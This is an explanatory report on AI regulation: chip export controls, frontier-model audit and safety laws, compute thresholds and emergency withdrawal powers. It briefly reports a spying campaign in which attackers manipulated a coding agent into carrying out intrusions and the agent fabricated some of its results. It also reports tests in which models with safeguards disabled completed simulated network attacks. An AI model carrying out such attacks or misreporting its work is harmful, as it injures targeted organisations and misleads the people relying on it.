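# Common rules across jurisdictions on AI chip exports, independent model audits and emergency withdrawal of AI models

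## The three kinds of rule and what would make them common

Governments regulate powerful AI models with three kinds of rule. Export rules restrict who may buy the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models. Audit and testing rules require developers to let outsiders examine their safety work or the model itself. Emergency powers let a government order a model's withdrawal. The United States, several of its states, the European Union, China and some other governments have each written at least one of these kinds of rule, and a company that makes chips, rents them out or trains models often has to follow several sets of rules at once.

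An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the program performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. Their developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

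### Chips

An early and detailed case for regulating AI through its hardware came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared compute with the other things that go into a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rated only compute high on all four of the properties they looked for:

- Outsiders can detect it, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
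- A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and pass on.
- Officials can count chips and measure how fast they run.
- Very few firms make them. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

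Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the supply chain is still extremely concentrated. Barnett also sees an advantage in acting early, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. A government that waits until the model exists has far more hardware to watch.

This approach has three weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites, so chips that a restricted buyer already owns become more useful over time. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that US policymakers chose compute largely because it is easy to measure and fits existing licensing systems, and so came to define dangerous AI by its inputs instead of its observed effects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that export controls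 provide no way to check how a buyer uses the chips after the sale, notice when a middleman diverts them through a third country, or stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power over the internet, though the controls assume that someone can do all three.

The chip rules also arose mainly from concerns other than safety. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its limits on sending advanced semiconductors to China to hold back China's military and keep its own technological lead, according to a June 2026 account by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. This matters for common rules because two governments might agree that someone should test frontier models while aiming their export controls at each other.

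Most of the vocabulary comes from the US rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include both sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under this rule, a Californian firm that shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Indian engineer has exported them to India.

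BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as the movement of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a distributor in Malaysia sends a server full of US-controlled chips to China, that is a re-export, even though the shipment doesn't leave from the United States and no American has to be involved.

A licence requirement is a duty to get the government's permission before an export or re-export. It differs from a ban because the government may grant permission, and many transactions don't need a licence. Whether one is needed depends on facts listed by BIS, chiefly what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For AI chips, the first of these depends on performance. A shipment may need no licence, may require the exporter to apply for one, or may qualify for a licence exception, which BIS defines as a standing authorisation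 to ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence.

### Checks on the developer and the model

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also has the most to gain from calling the model safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the same company competes for capability and market share while deciding whether its own product is too risky to release, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

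Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some relevant details, such as how a model might assist with biological weapons, should stay confidential, and most of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An independent auditor could instead read the private material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances.

The evidence that outside checks improve safety is decent but narrow. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers dealt with before releasing their models. This supports testing by capable public bodies with good access, but it is weaker evidence for audits by private firms that the developer picks and pays. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They also want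 the rules to be common because checks cost money, and if only some developers submit to them, the careful ones bear an expense that the careless ones avoid.

Compliance audits are easily confused with external model evaluations. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require, the framework being its written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. An external model evaluation tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, for instance by having outside experts try to get it to help with a cyber attack. Brundage and colleagues would like a single audit to cover both, but existing rules tend to cover only one. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to a comparison of the main laws by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,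 the auditor has to establish whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for signatories to bring in outside evaluators to test new frontier models. A developer could pass either check and fail the other. For example, it could pass a compliance audit by following a lax framework, even if its models' safeguards are weak.

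### Emergency withdrawal

Audits happen yearly and fines follow an investigation, so some harms could be over before an audit or investigation begins. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

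Only a few of those intrusions succeeded, and the agent made up some of its results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. But models have improved a lot since. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies reported results on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) completed the whole attack in six or seven of every ten attempts.

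A withdrawal order is a government's order to restrict, suspend, recall or shut down a model. It is useful if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone within hours or days, as Anthropic did with two models after a US order in June 2026. But the order only works on copies that the developer controls. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett argues that once a model exists, it may be infeasible to prove to other governments that every copy is gone. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also completed the simulated attack in July, in one of ten attempts, and an order to Moonshot could not retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

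EU law has the most explicit vocabulary here. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, a provision of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The definitions in European Commission's *Article 3* separate the last two. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, while recall means getting it back from those who already have it, or disabling it. (Strictly, these definitions cover AI "systems", the products that companies build on models, so applying them to a model takes some analogy.)

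People also call a withdrawal order a "take-down order", which invites confusion with the removal of online content. The US Take It Down Act, for example, requires a platform to remove an intimate image posted without the subject's consent, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from a member of the public, according to guidance from the US consumer protection agency (FTC, 2026). If an AI model made the image, the model goes on working. A withdrawal order leaves everything the model has produced online but takes the model away from every user, including those using it to run a hospital or defend a network.

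### A five-part test

A common baseline is a minimum set of duties that several jurisdictions impose in comparable form, so that a company that complies in one has largely complied in the others. Laws that look alike can still fall short of this, because five things need to match.

- **The trigger.** The rules should catch the same companies, models or goods. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of the developers they cover, while the EU's duties start at a lower amount of training compute.
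- **The duty.** The three states make a large developer publish its safety framework. Under the EU's code, a signatory gives its framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Both rules concern a "framework", but filing one in Brussels does not satisfy California.
- **The way of verifying it.** Earlier laws relied mainly on what developers wrote about themselves, and Illinois added an independent check, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. The same promise is worth more where somebody tests it.
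- **The penalty.** California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A jurisdiction that fined a share of revenue, or barred the model from sale, would be imposing a very different rule even if the wording of the duty were identical.
- **Binding force.** Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code, and METR notes that Meta declined. The AI Act behind the code binds Meta anyway, but Meta has to show compliance by some other adequate means. Guidelines with no law behind them would fail this part of the test.

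Rules that differ in degree are easier to reconcile than rules that differ in kind. New York and Illinois require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer that meets the shorter deadline meets all three states' rules, and the common minimum is 15 days. But if one jurisdiction requires a developer to publish a document and another requires it to file the document privately, complying with a stricter version of one rule does not satisfy the other.

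The test applies slightly differently to chips because an export licence is only one government's permission. An exporter who needs licences from two governments must get both, however similar their rules. A common baseline for chips would therefore mean that both governments control the same items, ask for the same evidence and tend to reach the same decision.

### How rules spread

States can agree on common rules, as groups of supplier states do for sensitive goods through four informal regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related technology. Members negotiate lists of items by consensus, and each government then writes its own controls. SIPRI notes that many non-members also use the lists, so an agreement can standardise which items trigger controls well beyond its members. But consensus gives every member a veto, which Russia has been using to block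 new items, and governments can still impose stricter controls alone, as the United States often has with chips.

Legislators can also copy each other's text. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, interprets the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which each state added a layer. Copying is quick and needs no negotiation. It tends to align triggers and duties first, but the laws can diverge again whenever one legislature amends its version.

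A single government's rules sometimes apply abroad. The US re-export rule continues to apply to a chip as it moves from country to country. According to the European Commission's guidance, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Such rules give companies in many countries the same binding duty without their own governments' agreement. But this requires leverage over the technology or over access to a large market, and few governments have much of either.

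Finally, a company may decide it is cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to run a different system for each market. Many global companies did this with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and Dunne expects many frontier developers to do the same with the state AI laws. This seems plausible for duties like writing a framework or commissioning an audit, where the work is much the same whoever requires it. It works badly where rules conflict, since no company can obey both a government that demands disclosure and one that forbids it. A company that adopts a practice voluntarily can also drop it wherever the law doesn't require it.

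## Working out which developers and models are covered

Most AI developers never train a model large enough for the frontier laws to apply. The EU, three US states and South Korea determine which models are covered mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and the American and Korean thresholds are ten times higher. China has no compute threshold and regulates services offered to the public.

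| Jurisdiction | What brings a developer in | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or one that the Commission designates | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California (SB 53) | A model above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | 1 January 2026 |
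| New York (RAISE Act) | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | A system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meets the science minister's criteria (draft decree) | 22 January 2026 |
| China (Interim Measures) | A generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 |

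### The EU's presumption

In the EU, compute stands in for ability. Under the AI Act's classification rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. (Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, images or video will usually count as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.)

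The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, which means a notification can be due before the model exists.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also exempt a model above that threshold from the systemic-risk obligations if the developer shows that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which arguments the Commission might accept.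 Developers can cite benchmark results showing that their model trails the leading models, but not safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing a risk that the model still has. The developer has to comply with the obligations while it waits for a decision.

The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a developer whose model is only just above 10^25 FLOP should have a better case for exemption each year. But the developer has to make that case itself, with evidence.

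### The three state laws

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures, although New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

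These figures came out of negotiation. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. New York originally required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 FLOP, as described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its governor and legislators later agreed to adopt California's definitions. The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

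Summaries of the New York law may be out of date. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still describes the law as having the $100 million cost test and a harm threshold of 100 people, but the amended text contains neither.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) estimated that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

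### South Korea and China

South Korea's act leaves the compute threshold to a decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the draft decree, a system also had to meet criteria that the science minister publishes, based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the government said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The act and decree took effect together on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. If the final decree kept the minister's criteria as a second condition, the minister can exclude a system above the threshold but can't add one below it.

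The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which is a measure of computer speed, but the decree counts the total operations used in training. The paper usefully distinguishes these "high-performance" systems from "high-impact" ones, which the act regulates because of where people use them, for instance in healthcare, energy or education. A very large model that helps run a hospital could fall under both sets of duties.

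According to The Asia Business Daily, the Korean government believed in September 2025 that no model anywhere had yet reached the threshold. That view looks out of date given KPMG's estimate, although the minister's criteria could still keep the Korean list shorter than the American one.

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use it without offering it to the public there. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The provider of a small public chatbot can therefore have duties in China that the developer of a far larger model kept in a private laboratory does not, which is close to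 the reverse of the American approach.

### Which harms count

The laws also differ in the harms that a covered developer has to consider. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
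- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The state laws exclude information already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

According to METR, the EU's code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as risks. The code sets no minimum number of casualties. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, which can result from harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

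The EU code and the state laws differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. If someone could use a model to deceive millions of voters, a developer that has signed the EU code has to assess that risk. The state laws don't require this, because deceiving voters is not on their list and need not injure anyone or damage property.

The state definition covers only cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, while the EU code's category has no such limit. In the spying campaign that Anthropic detected, for instance, lawyers could argue about whether the operators' few interventions were "meaningful". The state laws also list extortion and theft by an autonomous model, which have no separate entry in the EU code. An assessment written for the EU would probably cover most of the states' list, but one written only for California would leave out manipulation.

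South Korea's high-impact category depends on the sector and on risks to life, safety and basic rights. China's Interim Measures focus on content and prohibit material such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and false information.

### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the parameter.

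Take a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so its version uses the total number of parameters. If this model had 4 trillion parameters in total, using that number would give 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times too high.

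The Commission also accepts an estimate made by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. About 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at half their peak speed would give the same answer.

This model's training compute is nearly ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the American states' threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, and could easily exceed the state threshold. The state definitions give no formula or margin of error, but they count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Slightly more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP of that would take this model over 10^26. Its developer would be wise to assume that the state laws apply.

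The compute totals can also differ because the EU counts more kinds of work. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data.

### Fine-tuners, small companies and in-house models

Companies often adapt models that others trained. In the EU, the adapter generally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. If the adapter can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that withholds its compute figure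 could therefore make companies that build on its model more likely to take on a provider's duties.

Suppose a second company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt this model. In the EU, it becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. Its status under the state laws is less clear. Those laws count the original training run together with later modifications, which brings the total to 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the second company itself used less than half that amount. The more natural reading is probably that the company is not covered, but the wording is open to dispute.

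The three state laws place fewer duties on frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. These developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They don't have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit, and the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Revenue includes that of affiliates but not money raised from investors, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion but has little revenue would get this lighter treatment, while a laboratory owned by a large company would not. The EU's classification rule has no revenue test.

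Keeping a model in-house helps more in the EU. The EU duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, and the Commission includes internal use only where it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a laboratory uses purely for its own research would probably escape. (A model intended for sale in the EU would not, since the Commission treats its life as beginning with the main training run.)

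The state laws apply once training starts, whether or not the developer releases the model. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. So the state laws cover some in-house models that the EU's rules don't, even though the EU's compute threshold is lower.

### Whether compute is a good test

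The main objection to these thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold increasingly covers unremarkable models and misses smaller ones that can do what only very large models once could. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

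Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the problem worse. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the stronger model, so they can report a low total for a distilled model that has much of the stronger model's ability. A model can also give better answers by computing for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute.

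The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but says it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also says that nobody could write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Developers can estimate compute before training, when no one can test the model. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published studies on possible additions, including benchmarks and the reach of a model, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

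This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, and the EU mostly uses it that way, since officials can add a capable model below the threshold and remove a weak one above it. It is much less convincing for the state laws, where compute decides which models are covered. Officials could not add the model in the worked example under the state definitions, even if it turned out to be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make them by regulation.

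## Getting a United States licence to ship AI chips

The frontier AI laws count the operations used to train a model, while US export rules measure how fast a single chip can perform them. An exporter starts with the chip's speed, then checks where the chip is going, who will use it and who owns that user. These facts determine whether the exporter needs a licence and how likely BIS is to grant one. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip announced in 2023, is a useful example because BIS names it in the current rule on sales to China.

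### Classifying the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives every kind of controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, while other products containing these chips have codes ending in ".z". The controls still apply to a chip inside a server, and BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms this for sales to Chinese-owned companies.

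The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A typical AI chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference, so a manufacturer can't get a lower score by quoting the slower format. If two formats give different scores, the higher one counts.

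A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without this density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4,800, and let the buyer connect them.

Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In the chip's data sheet, Nvidia (2023) notes that this figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations involving zeros and can double the speed. BIS counts the speed without it:

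3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figure gives the same result, because the speed halves and the bit length doubles. The 64-bit figure gives a lower result, 67 × 64 = 4,288, so it doesn't count. The H200 therefore has more than three times the TPP that puts a chip in the controlled category. An exporter who missed the footnote would get 31,664 TPP and wrongly conclude that the H200 exceeds the 21,000 limit for the China route that BIS opened in 2026.

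### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a distributor could ship it from there to Thailand without it entering the United States. US rules still apply to that sale because of the foreign direct product rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that one part of this type of rule specifies the products, and the other specifies the destinations, uses or users that bring those products under US control.

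The product part covers an AI chip that meets the performance test if its maker produced it directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from US technology. The leading chip factories all depend on American tools, so this covers practically every advanced AI chip, including those designed by Chinese or European companies. The destination part covers the whole world, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

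A seller doesn't always need a licence for a chip that is under US jurisdiction. For example, if a Taiwanese distributor sells an H200 to a Japanese-owned hospital in Osaka, US export rules apply, but they will usually allow the sale without a licence.

Factories have to check their customers too. When a chip designer orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or other evidence overcomes the presumption. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to overcome it for designers that are based in countries where exports need a licence, or whose owners are based there. These rules are meant to stop a restricted company from designing its own AI chip and having a factory in a third country make it by describing it as something harmless.

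### Destination, customer and parent company

BIS has repeatedly changed which destinations need a licence. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers two versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. A revision that took effect on 17 November 2023 closed that gap by changing the technical test. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision also added a worldwide licence requirement for companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

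In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to ship advanced chips almost anywhere. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, 18 favoured countries, including the United States, would have had some relief. Most others would have had a national allocation, measured in total TPP. The rule also covered some model weights.

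The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters had to work from a text that BIS was ignoring. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) says the practical effect was probably small, since the office can't force BIS to enforce anything.

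The confusion was worst for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies into the same provision as the new worldwide requirement, so exporters asked whether both had lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, states that the older requirement had applied all along. Since November 2023, for example, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary.

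Quartz (2026) reported that the underlying question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. The guidance doesn't settle what happens to any chips they obtained. It lets "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, it doesn't define "bona fide".

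An exporter therefore has to trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS can penalise breaches on a strict-liability basis, so an honest mistake about ownership can still be a violation. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that recent enforcement cases have treated a customer's signed assurances as inadequate where other evidence pointed to a high probability that they were false.

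The exporter must separately check the Entity List, BIS's list of individually restricted foreign companies and organisations. BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027 a 2025 rule that would extend those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The suspension makes little difference to AI chips if the owner is Chinese, because the headquarters requirement already covers the subsidiary. It matters more if the listed owner is based in a country outside D:5.

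### The five-country requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to restricted buyers. The same rule restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (Readers of the text will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "AI", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.)

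Customers in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are based in the United States, provided the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. BIS says it requires licences because chips might be diverted, and a large American company may well be easier for US officials to supervise. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage, since they avoid the delay and possible refusal of a licence application.

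| Customer for an H200 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| In China or Macau, buying direct from the United States | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| In China or Macau, buying from a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Outside D:5 and Macau, but with an ultimate parent based there | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
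| In one of the five countries, with a US parent | No licence under the five-country requirement if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| In one of the five countries, with any other parent | Licence needed |
| In a country that BIS lists for national security or missile concerns, such as the United Arab Emirates | Licence usually needed |
| In most other countries, such as Germany, with a local parent | Usually no licence |

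The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting other senior officials. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. An exporter planning a data centre over several years can't safely assume that a country not on the list today will stay off it.

### The conditions for selling to China

Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to ship powerful AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them by default. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the licensing part of that policy into force on 15 January. BIS now reviews these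 applications case by case, so it may still refuse an exporter that meets every condition.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below each limit, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's B200, the main successor to the H200, exceeds both limits.

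Memory bandwidth is a separate test because a fast processor is of limited use if it has to wait for data. To produce each word or piece of a word, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory. If the model has 100 gigabytes of weights and needs all of them each time, an H200 can read them at most 48 times per second. This limits how fast the chip can generate text for a single user, whatever its TPP.

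The chip must also already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter then has to meet several further conditions:

- It must certify that the sale won't delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, and that making the chips won't take factory capacity away from production for US users.
- It must show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale there.
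- An independent laboratory must check every shipment in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in any party to the deal. It can test a sample that it picks from a batch.
- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers.
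- It must list any customers who will rent the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

If an application lacks these certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, BIS reverts to a presumption of denial. BIS expected the rule to add only about 100 applications a year, although one application can cover many chips.

The 50% cap limits a product's shipments to China to half the amount shipped to US customers, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. This is stricter than Morgan Lewis's description of the cap, which is that it ensures at least half of a product's supply serves the US market. The permitted amount grows with US sales, and each product has its own cap. If Nvidia had shipped 50,000 H200s to US customers, it could send 25,000 to China. The H200 matches the older H100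 in processing speed, so those chips could train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example in about 90 days. Nvidia's real US shipments are probably many times larger than 50,000.

The laboratory test is good evidence about the chip itself and could catch a manufacturer that supplied a faster chip than the licence describes, but it doesn't show what happens after delivery. For that, BIS relies largely on information that the exporter gets from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, but checking who logs into a server in China is much harder than measuring a chip in a US laboratory.

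The rule also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS will consider the company's application for H200s case by case if they are for a data centre in Shanghai, but will apply a presumption of denial if they are for a subsidiary's data centre in Singapore. This difference makes more sense as a way of channelling sales to Chinese companies through a single route, with testing, a quantity cap and a tariff, than as a way of keeping chips where US officials can more easily check on them.

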